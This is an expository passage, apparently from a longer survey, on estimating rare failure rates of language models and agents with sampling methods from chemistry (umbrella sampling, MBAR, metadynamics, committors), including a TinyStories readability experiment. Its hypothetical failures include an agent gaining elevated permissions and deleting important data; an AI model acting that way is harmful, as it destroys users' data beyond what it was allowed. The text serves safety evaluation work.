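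Real failures probably resemble the any-order events more than the single-token ones. An agent could delete a database through many different sequences of commands, and no one has a list of them. Yang and colleagues also built their search signals directly from the definition of each event, whereas an evaluator of a real agent would have to invent a signal. Their results are strong evidence that sampling from a trained proposal can estimate rates of 10⁻⁹ when the signal is good and the event is simple. They say the main obstacle to testing the method on complicated failures is the lack of verifiable reference rates.

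## Biasing along a chosen variable and joining the biased runs

Steering or retraining a model requires access to its internals. An evaluator can instead leave the model unchanged and push a Markov chain sampler towards runs that score highly on a measure related to the failure. Chemists call such a measure a collective variable, because it reduces the positions of many atoms to one number, such as the distance between two molecules. It could be a readability score for text, or the number of safety checks skipped so far for an agent.

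Reweighting is harder with a biased chain than with an altered model, because a chain shows only the relative frequencies of texts under the bias. If the bias is strong, the chain visits only extreme texts, and the evaluator cannot tell how rare these are compared with ordinary ones. The evaluator can solve this by running several chains with different amounts of bias, so that the ranges of scores they visit overlap. These overlaps link the extreme texts to the ordinary ones step by step.

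### Umbrella sampling

This approach goes back to Torrie and Valleau's *Nonphysical Sampling Distributions in Monte Carlo Free-Energy Estimation* (1977), where they called it umbrella sampling. They wanted to compute free energies. In suitable units, the free energy of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability, so a state whose free energy is higher by 10 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less probable. The lecture notes *Free energies reaction coordinates* use this figure to show why an ordinary simulation records no samples near a barrier, the unlikely range between two common states. Torrie and Valleau sampled from artificial distributions that made the unlikely states more probable, then reweighted the samples to correct for the change. They tested the method on a standard simple model of a fluid, including under conditions where liquid and gas coexist.

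Another set of lecture notes, *Umbrella sampling*, describes the 1977 method as a single simulation drawn from one broad distribution that covers all the conditions of interest. The drawback is that someone has to choose the weight of each condition in advance, and good weights depend on the free energies that the simulation is meant to find. A common alternative is to split the range of the collective variable into windows, each a biased distribution concentrated on part of the range. The procedure is as follows:

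1. Choose windows that overlap and together cover everything from ordinary scores to failures.
2. Run a sampler in each window. In the simplest version, it rejects every proposed move that would leave the window.
3. Make a histogram of the scores from each window.
4. Rescale the histograms so that they agree where they overlap.
5. Scale the joined histogram so that its total is 1, and read off the probability of a failure.

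### A ladder of three windows

Suppose scores run from 0 to 39, and the judge counts a score of 30 or more as a failure. The evaluator uses three windows that cover scores of 0–19, 10–29 and 20–39, and draws 10,000 samples in each. The counts might look like this:

| Score | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Joined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 9,600 | – | – | 0.958 |
| 10–19 | 400 | 9,500 | – | 0.0399 |
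| 20–29 | – | 500 | 9,900 | 0.00210 |
| 30–39 | – | – | 100 | 0.0000212 |

A window excludes the scores outside it but does not change the proportions inside it, so the ratios within each window also hold for the target distribution. In window 1, scores of 10–19 are 1/24 as common as scores of 0–9. In window 2, scores of 20–29 are 1/19 as common as scores of 10–19, and in window 3, failures are 1/99 as common as scores of 20–29.

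Multiplying the three ratios shows that failures are 1/45,144 as common as scores of 0–9. The four relative probabilities are 1, 1/24, 1/456 and 1/45,144, which add up to 1.0439. Dividing 1/45,144 by this total gives a failure rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

If the samples are independent, the squared relative errors of the three ratios add up. Each squared error is close to 1 divided by the smaller count, which gives a total relative error of about 12%. Plain counting would need about 3.2 million runs for the same accuracy, roughly a hundred times the 30,000 used here. In 30,000 ordinary runs, the expected number of failures is 0.6.

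The advantage over plain counting grows as failures get rarer, because each extra window lowers the smallest measurable probability by a fixed factor. Four more windows with the same proportions as window 2 would reach a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 70,000 independent samples in total, and the relative error would rise only to about 15%. The number of samples needed therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of the rarity, rather than in proportion to it as in plain counting.

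However, samples from a Markov chain are not independent. If only one sample in 20 adds new information, the relative error of the three-window estimate rises from 12% to 54%.

### Pooling the samples

Multiplying ratios becomes awkward when several windows overlap in the same place and give slightly different answers. The weighted histogram analysis method (WHAM), published in 1992, combines all the counts at once. Let n(r) be the number of samples from all windows that fall in the score range r. Then

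P(r) = n(r) / Σ (N_k / Z_k), summed over the windows k that cover r

Here N_k is the number of samples drawn in window k, and Z_k is the probability that an ordinary run falls in that window. Dividing N_k by Z_k gives the number of ordinary runs expected to produce N_k samples in the window. Window 3 has a Z of 0.00212, so its 10,000 samples correspond to about 4.7 million ordinary runs. A hundred failures in 4.7 million runs is again a rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁵.

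The formula is circular because each Z_k is a sum of the probabilities P(r) that the evaluator wants to find. A computer solves it by guessing the Z values, using them to calculate the probabilities, updating the Z values from those probabilities, and repeating until the values stop changing.

Instead of hard edges, the evaluator can use the exponential bias introduced earlier, with score s and strength b. This gives an exponentially tilted distribution:

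p_b(y) = e^{b s(y)} p(y) / Z(b)

The constant Z(b) is the average of e^{b s(y)} over ordinary runs, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. High scores are rare but get a large boost, so the tilted distribution typically concentrates on a limited range of scores. Raising b moves this range upwards, so each value of b acts as a window with soft edges. Setting b = 0 gives the unaltered model.

Suppose the evaluator draws N_k samples with strength b_k, for k from 1 to K, and N samples in total. If we put all the samples together, a share N_k/N of them comes from the kth tilted distribution. We can treat the pool as a sample from a single mixture distribution with those shares, and use the mixture as the proposal. The importance weight of a text is then

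w(y) = 1 / Σ (N_k / N) × e^{b_k s(y)} / Z_k, summed over k from 1 to K

The model's own probability p(y) has cancelled, so the score alone determines the weight. The constants Z_k are still unknown, but each is an average over ordinary runs, and we can estimate such averages from the same weighted samples:

Z_j = (1/N) Σ w(yₙ) e^{b_j s(yₙ)}, summed over all N samples, for each j from 1 to K

This gives K equations for the K unknown constants, which also appear in the weights. Shirts and Chodera (2008), in *Statistically optimal analysis of samples from multiple equilibrium states*, call the method the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio, or MBAR, because with two distributions it reduces to an older method by Charles Bennett. Repeated substitution, as in WHAM, reaches the solution from any starting guess. The equations determine the constants only up to a common factor, so the evaluator sets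 Z(0) = 1 for the unaltered model. The estimated failure rate is then the average of w(y)Φ(y) over the pool, as in ordinary importance sampling.

Dorman and colleagues print the shares N_k/N as 1/N_k. This must be a misprint, because the shares have to add up to 1, and a share of 1/N_k would give the smallest sample the most influence. Shirts and Chodera multiply the term for each distribution by N_k, and Shirts (2017), in *Reweighting from the mixture distribution*, writes the shares as N_k/N. Dorman and colleagues did the calculation with pymbar, the standard program for MBAR, so the misprint should not affect their results.

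Oddly, these equations give the same answer even if we forget which distribution each sample came from. As Shirts explains, the weight depends only on how probable a text is under the whole mixture.

MBAR also needs no histogram bins. WHAM treats all samples in a bin alike, which introduces an error if the bias varies within the bin, but narrower bins contain too few samples. Shirts and Chodera show that MBAR gives the result WHAM approaches as its bins shrink to zero width. In the three-window example, the bias is constant within each range, so the two methods agree.

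Pooling can make error bars much smaller. Shirts and Chodera applied MBAR to laboratory recordings of a short piece of DNA that folds back on itself, pulled apart with 16 different constant forces. Each recording contained 50,000 length measurements. They wanted the distribution of lengths at one force, including lengths that were rare at that force but common at others. In the poorly sampled range, pooling made the error bars more than ten times smaller than those from the recording at that force alone. Achieving the same reduction by collecting more data at that force would have required over a hundred times as much data, while pooling used only 16 times as much.

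### Correlated samples

For large independent samples, MBAR has the lowest variance of any known method of this kind. The guide *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* (2020) says that MBAR's built-in error estimate is very accurate if every distribution has enough samples. But Shirts and Chodera warn that the estimate can be far too small when successive samples resemble each other, as they do in a Markov chain.

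Their remedy is to thin the samples. For a given variable, let τ be the sum of the correlations between its values at one step and at each later step. One independent sample is then worth about

g = 1 + 2τ

correlated ones. The evaluator computes g for several relevant variables and keeps one sample in every g, using the largest value found. This thinning can be severe. *Constrained dynamics of localized excitations causes a non-equilibrium phase transition* (2011), which applied MBAR to whole simulated trajectories of a glass-forming liquid, kept only every thousandth trajectory. The remedy also depends on the list of variables, since a slow variable that nobody thought to measure has no effect on g.

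*Understanding the Sources of Error in MBAR through Asymptotic Analysis* (Li, Van Koten and colleagues, 2022) gives an error formula that allows for correlated samples and splits the total error into a contribution from each chain. In the paper's tests, slow relaxation within individual windows contributed considerably to the total. A ladder can therefore be inaccurate if one window relaxes slowly, even with many samples in every window. The split could help an evaluator decide which chains to run longer.

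### How much overlap is enough

If no window contained both ordinary and extreme scores, directly or through a series of overlaps, the data would say nothing about their relative probability. The overlap matrix measures how well the windows connect. Its entry for windows i and j is

O_ij = average over samples from window j of N_i p_i(y) / Σ N_k p_k(y)

where p_i is the distribution of window i and the sum runs over all windows. The fraction is the probability that a sample with its label removed came from window i. The entry is therefore high when samples from window j could easily have come from window i.

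In the example, 4% of the samples from window 1 have scores of 10–19. A score in this range is much more common in window 2, where 95% of samples have one. An unlabelled sample with such a score has a 0.95/(0.95 + 0.04) chance of having come from window 2, or 96%. The entry for the two windows is 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.038. The full matrix is:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0 |
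| Window 2 | 0.038 | 0.914 | 0.048 |
| Window 3 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.952 |

A common rule of thumb is that the overlap between neighbouring windows should be at least 0.03. Dorman and colleagues take it from guidelines for free-energy calculations that Klimovich, Shirts and Mobley published in 2015. The example narrowly meets this threshold. The zeros for windows 1 and 3 do not matter, because window 2 connects them, but the windows must not fall into two groups with no overlap between them.

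The rule is stricter than necessary if the samples are independent. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 samples from window 1 fell in the shared range. The entry would be about 0.01, well below the threshold, but the ratio would have a relative error of only 10%. If the samples come from a chain, however, all 100 might come from a single brief visit to the shared range, and the ratio could be badly wrong. A wider overlap gives some protection against this. When an overlap is too small, the evaluator can add a window in the gap and keep all the existing samples.

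Lee, Santana-Gijzen and Weare (2026), in *Sampling with collective variables*, give conditions under which a ladder works. They study a relative of MBAR that finds the constants from a different overlap matrix, and prove that the computation needed for a given relative error grows only polynomially as the required error shrinks, even for rare events. One condition is that the probability does not fall too steeply along the collective variable, because neighbouring windows would then hardly overlap. Another is that the collective variable captures every direction in which the sampler moves slowly, so that among runs with the same score, the sampler can get from any kind to any other quickly. The theorem covers continuous quantities such as the positions of atoms, so it does not apply directly to text, but a text sampler faces the same difficulty.

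Adding more collective variables makes the slow-direction condition easier to meet, but the bounds on the computation required grow exponentially with the number of variables. A grid with ten windows along each variable has 10 windows for one variable, 100 for two and 1,000 for three.

### Building up the bias during the run

An evaluator often does not know in advance how strong a bias each range of scores needs. *Adaptive Umbrella Sampling* (Mezei, 1987) describes a procedure that finds the bias from the simulation, by repeatedly updating the bias and matching the distributions where they overlap.

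Metadynamics, which Alessandro Laio and Michele Parrinello introduced in 2002, updates the bias continually during a single run. The run starts without a bias. At regular intervals, the method adds a small penalty to the collective variable's current value and to nearby values. The most visited values collect the largest penalties, which gradually push the sampler towards values it has not yet visited. Eventually the penalties cancel the differences in probability, and the sampler visits all values about equally often.

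Once the total penalty V(s) makes all scores equally common, e^{−V(s)} times the original probability of s is constant, so V(s) equals the logarithm of that probability plus a constant. If the penalty is 11 units lower near a score of 35 than near a score of 5, then under the original distribution scores near 35 are e⁻¹¹, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, times as probable as scores near 5.

While the penalties are still changing, the samples do not come from any fixed distribution, so the weights described above do not apply directly. One solution is to freeze the penalties, draw new samples, and reweight those. A later version, well-tempered metadynamics, adds smaller and smaller penalties so that the bias gradually stops changing.

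Metadynamics removes the need to choose windows, but it still depends on the choice of collective variable. In *From Enhanced Sampling to Reaction Profiles*, Trizio and Parrinello (2021) describe both umbrella sampling and metadynamics as ways of increasing fluctuations along the chosen variables, and they call that choice critical to success.

### Rare completions of children's stories

Dorman and colleagues used the ladder on TinyStories-8M. They gave the model the same opening each time, about a forest where a rhinoceros lived. They chose the bias strengths in advance and joined the samples with MBAR.

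They used two collective variables. One was the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the completion. The other was the automated readability index, which roughly corresponds to the school grade needed to understand a text:

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43

An index value of 1 corresponds to an age of five or six, and 14 to a university student. Since the model learned from simple stories, text with a high value is an unwanted output and serves as a harmless stand-in for a safety failure. The index is capped at 15 because a few texts with extremely high values and high probabilities made the chain reject nearly everything else.

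The sampler is the one described earlier, which cuts a text at a random point and has the model write a new ending. Chemists developed this method for simulated trajectories, which also unfold step by step from a starting point, and they call it transition path sampling.

A talk by Dorman and colleagues gives an example that opens with "The sky is". The current text continues with "blue and cloudy. What day is it?" and has an index of −3.86. The model proposes "blue, radiant and dazzling" instead. The new sentence has 30 letters in seven words, which gives an index of 2.26. The sampler accepts the new text because its index is higher.

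The next proposal changes "dazzling" to "cloudy" and lowers the index to 0.91. With a bias strength of 0.1, the acceptance probability is e^{0.1 × (0.91 − 2.26)}, or 0.87. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.94, which is above 0.87, so it rejects the change and counts the old sentence again.

In the full experiment, the samplers ran through ten bias strengths towards high values of each variable and ten towards low values. Each chain started with a weak bias and moved on to stronger ones, using the last text from one stage as the first text of the next, so that it never had to jump from an ordinary text to an extreme one. The drawbacks are that the stages of a chain have to run in sequence and that samples from different stages are weakly related.

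Each chain ran for 40,000 steps at each bias strength, so ten chains in each direction gave 400,000 samples per strength, for a total of about 8 million completions per variable. Since a step rewrites half of the completion on average, this took about 4 × 10⁸ tokens. The comparison sample of about 4.2 million ordinary completions used a similar number of tokens.

Dorman and colleagues dropped the early samples from each stage and all samples from bias strengths where the Gelman–Rubin statistic showed too much disagreement between chains. They also added 200,000 ordinary completions to connect the biased distributions to the unaltered model. This left about 7 million samples for the readability variable. All neighbouring distributions met the 0.03 rule.

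### How far the estimates can be trusted

Plain sampling found readability values only within the range of the training stories, while the biased chains went well beyond it, so the joined histogram reached much further into the tails. Four other openings gave similar results with half as many steps, except that for one, the biased samples did not extend the low end of the histogram.

In their talk, Dorman and colleagues report estimating probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, which they call a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. The factor seems to come from comparing a million samples with the 10¹⁴ ordinary ones needed to see such an event once, and it does not compare the two methods at equal accuracy. The ordinary completions can check the estimates only down to probabilities of about 10⁻⁶, so estimates below that, across the remaining eight orders of magnitude,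 depend entirely on the chains and the joining.

The paper provides two kinds of evidence about errors in this range. The first is a set of 96% confidence intervals from a bootstrap. Dorman and colleagues drew whole chains at random with replacement and repeated the entire analysis, doing this 100 times to see how much the estimates varied. Drawing whole chains is a sensible way to allow for the similarity of neighbouring samples.

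In the tails, these intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than the Wilson intervals from plain sampling. For bins with no plain samples, the comparison needed an assumed value for the plain estimate, and one of the two values used was the MBAR estimate. A bootstrap also cannot reveal an error that all the chains share, because if every chain misses the same kind of text, every resample of the chains misses it too.

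The other evidence comes from comparing the final estimates with those from only the first half of the steps at each bias strength. Most estimates changed little when the chains doubled in length, but some in the tails changed by nearly their full final value. Dorman and colleagues conclude that the tail estimates could still change substantially with more steps but are probably of the right order of magnitude.

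This conclusion seems somewhat generous for the worst bins. They divided the change from lengthening the chains by the final estimate, so an increase can never exceed 1. An estimate that doubled scores 0.5, one that grew tenfold scores 0.9, and one that grew a thousandfold scores 0.999. A change close to 1 could therefore mean that the chains had hardly reached the relevant texts in the first half of their steps. It would then be hard to say how much doubling the chain length again might add to the estimate.

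The changes were similar in size to the half-widths of the confidence intervals, or slightly smaller. Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend using extra computing time to run longer chains. Longer chains reduce both the random error and the systematic error from chains that have not yet settled, whereas more chains of the same length reduce only the random error.

Many of the completions with the most extreme readability index values consisted of a syllable repeated dozens of times, which the formula counts as one very long word. The model gave some of these texts a fairly high probability, although nothing like them appears in its training stories. The estimates are therefore rates of high index values rather than of sophisticated prose, and someone worried about difficult vocabulary would need a different measure.

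Because the method needs only completions, an outside evaluator could in principle test a commercial model through its ordinary interface, as long as the interface lets the evaluator write the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it. Dorman and colleagues used roughly 10⁹ tokens for their histograms, which they compare with the more than 10¹⁵ that Google reported processing in a month. At that rate, Google processes 10⁹ tokens in a few seconds. Testing agents would take more computation, since a single run can take thousands of tokens and the evaluator has to score every proposed run.

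### Why a yes-or-no outcome cannot guide the chain

Using the failure itself as the collective variable doesn't help the sampler find its first failure. Suppose the score is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The formulas still hold, but all harmless texts have the same score, so the chain accepts every harmless proposal and moves among ordinary texts just as it would without a bias. If the failure rate is 10⁻⁶, the chain needs about a million proposals to find its first failure, which is no better than plain counting.

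A stronger bias does not help the chain find failures, because it only affects what happens once the chain has reached one. To make half of the samples failures, the factor e^b has to be about a million. A chain at a failure then accepts only about one in a million harmless proposals, so it would stay among failures similar to the first one for a very long time. A ladder of weaker biases does not help either. Each bias strength changes the proportion of failures in the distribution, but none favours texts that are halfway to a failure, because they score the same as other harmless texts.

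Dorman and colleagues therefore recommend biasing along a related variable that can take many values. For unsafe answers, they suggest counting words that tend to appear in unsafe text. Like a crude search signal in Yang and colleagues' method, an imprecise proxy does not change the rate being estimated, but it can leave some kinds of failure poorly sampled. Biasing toward suspicious words would make openly dangerous answers more common in the sample, but it would do little to increase the number of answers that give harmful instructions in innocent language. Dorman and colleagues list applying the method to a safety measure on a larger model as future work.

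## What a chosen variable can and cannot capture

A collective variable summarizes a whole run in one or a few numbers. Many runs share the same value, but they may differ greatly in how likely they are to fail.

### What survives the compression

Write s for the score of a run and P(s) for the probability that an ordinary run has that score. A bias that depends only on the score changes how often each score occurs but does not change the mix of runs within a score. Under the exponential bias, a text has probability e^{bs}p(y)/Z(b) and its score has probability e^{bs}P(s)/Z(b). Dividing the first by the second gives

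p_b(y | s) = p(y) / P(s) = p(y | s)

Umbrella sampling can therefore recover P(s) if the sampler in each window visits every kind of run at each score in the right proportions. The evaluator needs only P(s) when the score itself defines the failure, for example when any text above a certain readability index counts as a failure.

Most failures are not functions of a score. The failure rate is then

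p = Σ P(s) c(s), summed over all scores s

where c(s) is the share of runs with score s that fail. The evaluator has to estimate c(s) from the runs sampled at that score, and the bias does not help with this. If one run in a hundred with a given score is of some dangerous kind, it is still one in a hundred under the strongest bias. A poor variable doesn't make the reweighting formula wrong. It leaves a hard sampling problem inside each score, and the estimate goes wrong when the sampler does not finish that part of the work.

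### The committor

The committor of a partial run is the probability that the run ends in the failure if the unaltered system continues it. In chemistry, it is the probability that a molecule, released from a given arrangement with random velocities, reaches the final state before it returns to the initial one. *Nonlinear reaction coordinate analysis in the reweighted path ensemble* (Lechner, Rogal and colleagues, 2010) calls the committor the best possible reaction coordinate, a chemist's term for a variable that measures how far a change has progressed.

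The agent described earlier deletes important data only if four independent steps all go wrong, each with probability 0.01. Its committor starts at 10⁻⁸ and rises to 10⁻⁶ after one wrong step, 10⁻⁴ after two, 0.01 after three and 1 after four. If any step goes right, the committor drops to zero. The number of wrong steps so far is therefore not enough to determine the committor. It is 2 for a run whose first two steps both went wrong, and also for a run with two wrong steps out of three, but the first run has a committor of 10⁻⁴ and the second can no longer fail.

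For a language model, the committor g of a partial text is an average over the possible next tokens. Yang and colleagues write it as

g(y₁ … y_ℓ) = Σ p(u | y₁ … y_ℓ) × g(y₁ … y_ℓ u), summed over all tokens u

For a finished text, g is 1 if the judge counts it as a failure and 0 if not, so in principle a computer could work backwards from the finished texts to the beginning.

An evaluator who knew g could build the ideal proposal from the earlier discussion of importance sampling, one token at a time. It would multiply each token's probability by the factor by which that token changes the committor:

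q(u | y₁ … y_ℓ) = p(u | y₁ … y_ℓ) × g(y₁ … y_ℓ u) / g(y₁ … y_ℓ)

The averaging rule makes these probabilities add up to 1. Over a whole run, each committor in a numerator cancels with the same committor in the next denominator, which leaves p(y)Φ(y)/p, as required. For the four-step agent, the factor for a wrong step is always 100, so every step goes wrong. The proposal would also sample every other route to the failure in the right proportion, including routes that nobody had thought of.

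However, the committor of an empty text is the failure rate itself, so computing this ideal score includes solving the original problem, as Yang and colleagues point out. Estimating it by simulation is no easier, since a partial run with a committor of 10⁻⁴ needs about a million continuations for a 10% relative error.

Training a model to predict the committor requires many examples of the event. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (2026) built such a model for one small molecule from 7,479 successful transitions. Chemists can collect that many because they know what the final state looks like and can start simulations partway between the two states. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, plain sampling would need about 7.5 billion runs to produce as many failures. An evaluator could write half-finished bad runs by hand and let the AI continue them, but that would not show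 how often the AI reaches those points on its own.

Even the exact committor does not capture when a run's outcome will be decided. Krivov (2016) calls it the optimal coordinate between two end states, but notes that movement along it is not Markovian, meaning its next value can depend on more than its current value. Two partial runs might both have a committor of 0.1, with one decided by the next token and the other by a token a thousand tokens later. This difference does not affect the failure rate, but it would matter to someone predicting when a failure will occur.

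### Two kinds of run with the same score

Suppose that among partial runs with a certain score, 99% have a committor of 10⁻⁴ and 1% have a committor of 0.1. The average is

0.99 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1.1 × 10⁻³

The dangerous 1% of partial runs contributes 10⁻³ to this average, so it produces 91% of the failures. An evaluator who samples 50 independent partial runs has a 61% chance of drawing only the common kind, and would then estimate the average at 10⁻⁴, which is 11 times too low. Estimating the average to within 10% would take about 8,200 partial runs, even if the exact committor of each were known.

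The average failure rate at this score does not reveal the mixture, because it would be the same if every partial run with the score had a committor of 1.1 × 10⁻³. Continuing each partial run once would not reveal the mixture either, because a randomly chosen run would fail with probability 1.1 × 10⁻³ in both cases. To detect the mixture, the evaluator has to continue the same partial run several times.

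Chemists do this with the committor test, which Lechner and colleagues trace to the work on alanine dipeptide described below. It has four steps:

1. Fix the variable at one value, usually the least probable one between the two states.
2. Collect many independent states with that value, for example by umbrella sampling.
3. Continue each state many times with fresh random choices.
4. Record the fraction of continuations that reach the final state, and make a histogram of these fractions.

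If the variable captures everything that affects the outcome, all the states have about the same committor and the histogram has one peak. Two peaks mean that something outside the variable largely decides the outcome. *Learning reaction coordinates via cross-entropy minimization* (Mori, Okazaki and colleagues, 2020) gives about 100 continuations per state as typical. With 100 continuations, a committor estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, so the peak has some width even for a perfect variable. The test takes a lot of computation because each new candidate variable needs its own collection of states.

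An evaluator could apply the test to the example by continuing 1,000 partial runs 100 times each. About ten of the common runs would produce one failure each, and the rest none. The ten or so dangerous runs would average ten failures each and form a small separate group in the histogram around 0.1.

The test result depends on which partial runs are included. If the dangerous kind made up one in 100,000 instead of one in 100, a collection of 1,000 would almost certainly contain none, and the histogram would look reassuring. A Markov chain that got stuck among runs of one kind would also produce a single peak, because its sample would lack the other kind.

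### Ion pairs in water

When salt dissolves, touching sodium and chloride ions move apart, so the distance between them seems the obvious variable to choose. In 1999, Geissler, Dellago and Chandler simulated one such pair in water with transition path sampling, which collects real transitions without needing a collective variable to guide it.

When a pair of particles separates in water, the transition states occur over a broad range of distances. From these states, the pair is equally likely to separate or return to contact. No single distance marks the transition, because the surrounding water molecules also have to rearrange.

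Using the distance alone also gave the wrong rate. Transition state theory estimates a rate from how often the system reaches the top of the barrier, assuming that it does not turn back after crossing. With the distance as its variable, the theory predicted that a pair would stay in contact for about 3 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), but pairs in the simulations stayed together for about 20.

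Geissler and colleagues attribute the difference to free-energy barriers in the arrangement of the water, which the calculation had left out. The alternative explanation was that the water randomly buffets the ions. Buffeting would act as friction, which a correction factor could represent, whereas a barrier in the water means the chosen variable is incomplete.

*What Rate Theories Compute* (2026) recounts how Mullen, Shea and Peters later ran the committor test on a sodium chloride pair. They took configurations at the ion distance where the free energy was highest and found two peaks in the distribution of committor values. Depending on the water, some arrangements mostly went back into contact and others mostly separated. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* (2026) says the two peaks reported in such studies are near 0 and 1, so at that distance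 the water nearly determines the outcome.

*Deep learning of committor for ion dissociation and interpretable analysis* (2025) describes a neural network trained to predict the committor from many measurements of the water, and identifies which measurements its predictions depended on. For the ions to separate, more water has to gather around the sodium, and the water shared by both ions' shells has to thin out. The distance between the ions describes the committor much better when combined with a measure of either change.

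Mullen, Shea and Peters also found that a variable can predict the committor better yet give a worse estimate of the rate from transition state theory. With the distance alone, the transmission coefficient, which is the true rate divided by that estimate, was 0.29. Adding water variables chosen to predict the committor narrowed the committor histogram around one half, but the coefficient fell to about 0.07 because more trajectories crossed the dividing line and came back. When they also took account of how the system moved, they selected the distance, the density of water between the ions and the number of water molecules attached to both ions. The committor test can therefore reveal a missing variable, but passing it does not guarantee that a shortcut formula for the rate will be accurate.

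### Alanine dipeptide

Alanine dipeptide is a small molecule that chemists use as a test case because its backbone bends like a protein's. Two rotation angles, φ and ψ, traditionally describe its shape, and plotting them clearly separates its stable forms. In *Reaction coordinates of biomolecular isomerization*, Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler (2000) used transition path sampling to study how the molecule changes between these forms. They found that in a vacuum, the change also depends on a third angle, θ. In water, it depends on the surrounding molecules too, in a more specific way than friction models can capture.

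According to Mori and colleagues, the 2000 study found committors spread rather evenly at the supposed transition state, without the two peaks seen for ions. A broad, flat histogram is therefore also a sign that the variables are incomplete.

Mori and colleagues re-examined the vacuum case with 2,000 configurations, running 100 short simulations from each. Configurations with a committor near one half were scattered over the plot of φ and ψ, with no clear boundary between configurations that went one way and those that went the other.

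They then fitted a single variable to the committors, using the sines and cosines of 45 angles. Terms in φ and θ received the largest weights. In the held-out half of the data, the committors of configurations near the midpoint of the new variable had one peak, at about 0.6, and none were below 0.1 or above 0.9. The peak should ideally be at 0.5, so the fit was good but not perfect.

The case in water took longer to solve. In *Automatic Method for Identifying Reaction Coordinates in Complex Systems*, Ma and Dinner (2005) trained neural networks to predict the committor while a search procedure tried different combinations of inputs. They found the first set of variables shown to be sufficient to specify the transition state. The missing factor was an electrical twisting force that the water exerts on one bond of the backbone. Earlier attempts to describe the water's effect had failed because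 many water molecules, some of them far away, contribute to this force.

Yet φ and ψ work very well for biased sampling. Bonati, Rizzi and Parrinello (2020), in *Data-Driven Collective Variables for Enhanced Sampling*, call them a nearly ideal pair for this molecule and describe them as its slowest variables. They probably work well because θ adjusts quickly once φ and ψ are fixed, so a simulation in each window samples θ properly without biasing it. An evaluator needs variables that account for the slow changes to recover a distribution, and also needs the fast variables that affect the outcome to predict what a particular partial run will do.

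### The failure and the signal used to find it

Because the ideal variable is unattainable, Yang and colleagues use the judge to define the failure and steer the altered model with the separate search signal described earlier. This signal should tend to rise as failures become more likely and be about equally high for all the ways of failing.

Recall and precision, two terms from the study of classifiers, describe how well the signal matches failure. Recall is the share of failures that lie in the region the signal favours, and precision is the share of that region that consists of failures. For estimating a rate, it makes sense to measure recall by probability under the target distribution, because a thousand routes to failure that the original model almost never takes matter less than one that it takes often.

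When the chosen variable has low precision, most runs are wasted on non-failures. Suppose the favoured region contains every failure, but only one in a thousand of the altered model's runs is a failure. If the weights are even, reducing the error to 10% takes about 100,000 runs, whether the true rate is 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. The evaluator can see the problem, because failures are few and the error bar is wide.

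Low recall is more dangerous than low precision because it can go unnoticed, as with the agent's second route to deleting the data. In the example with two kinds of partial run, a signal that favoured only the common kind would cover 9% of the failures. If the altered model almost never produced the other 91%, the estimate would usually be 11 times too low. Yang and colleagues therefore require high recall and treat precision as optional.

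One way to get high recall is to build the signal from something every failure must include. In Yang and colleagues' example, a failure occurs when an agent gains elevated permissions and issues a destructive delete command. A signal that rewards delete commands also favours harmless attempts by agents without the permissions, but it misses no failures. Their preliminary experiments suggest that the method tolerates such a broad signal, though the errors grow with the mismatch between signal and failure.

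Such a condition is harder to find when we define the failure by its outcome. If the failure is the loss of important data, an agent can cause it without issuing a delete command, by overwriting a file or shortening backup retention. Rewarding delete commands may have looked like a safe choice, but it would then have low recall.

The output of a classifier that separates harmful from harmless finished runs could also serve as the variable. Chemists have tried the equivalent, training a neural network to tell two stable states apart and then biasing along its output. For alanine dipeptide, Bonati and colleagues gave the network 45 distances between atoms and got sampling comparable to biasing φ and ψ directly. Trizio and Parrinello caution that such results are not guaranteed in general, because the training contains no explicit information about the states in between. They also found that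 a network that pushes the two states too far apart describes the transition poorly.

A harm classifier that scores nearly every text close to 0 or 1 would have the same defect, and would guide the search little better than the yes-or-no outcome does. The model's internal activations may be a more informative basis for a score. Training the classifier also requires examples of the failure. Chemists can get the equivalent examples by starting a simulation in the final state.

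A signal with good recall can still fail if the sampler moves too slowly. Yang and colleagues tested Dorman and colleagues' Markov chain method on events with verified rates, and it found no occurrences of events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the chain's local changes, which seldom reach isolated groups of failures. However, Yang and colleagues developed a competing method. Dorman and colleagues also report much smaller probabilities for the readability index, which changes more gradually as the text changes. Still, the explanation is consistent with the slow movement of text openings described earlier.

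### The price of extra variables

Adding a variable separates runs that used to share a score. In the example, a yes-or-no variable that marked the dangerous kind would solve the problem and only double the number of windows. But the evaluator has to know which variable to add. Covering every combination of 20 yes-or-no candidates would take about a million windows.

Lee and colleagues prove how many samples per window are enough in their version of umbrella sampling. For d collective variables, a relative error of ε and a probability of at most δ that the estimate misses that target, the number for a smoothly varying quantity is

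N = e^{Õ(d³)} / (ε²δ) × Cᵈ

where C is a polynomial in several constants, including how steeply the probability changes along the variables and how slowly the sampler moves among runs that share a value. The Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. Ignoring those, e^{d³} is about 3 for one variable, 3,000 for two and 5 × 10¹¹ for three.

For a yes-or-no event such as a failure, the bound has a further factor of 1/ε^d, where ε is the error and d is the number of variables, because the windows must lie closer together. Halving the error doubles this factor with one variable and multiplies it by eight with three.

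These are upper bounds, and a real calculation with three variables may need far fewer samples. But Lee and colleagues consider the exponential growth unavoidable unless one assumes more about how the probability is spread over the variables.

The simplest form of the theorem also requires the collective variables to determine the event completely. The failures must form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Failures defined by a readability index above a threshold and below the cap meet this condition, but failures reached by two unrelated routes in separate parts of the space do not.

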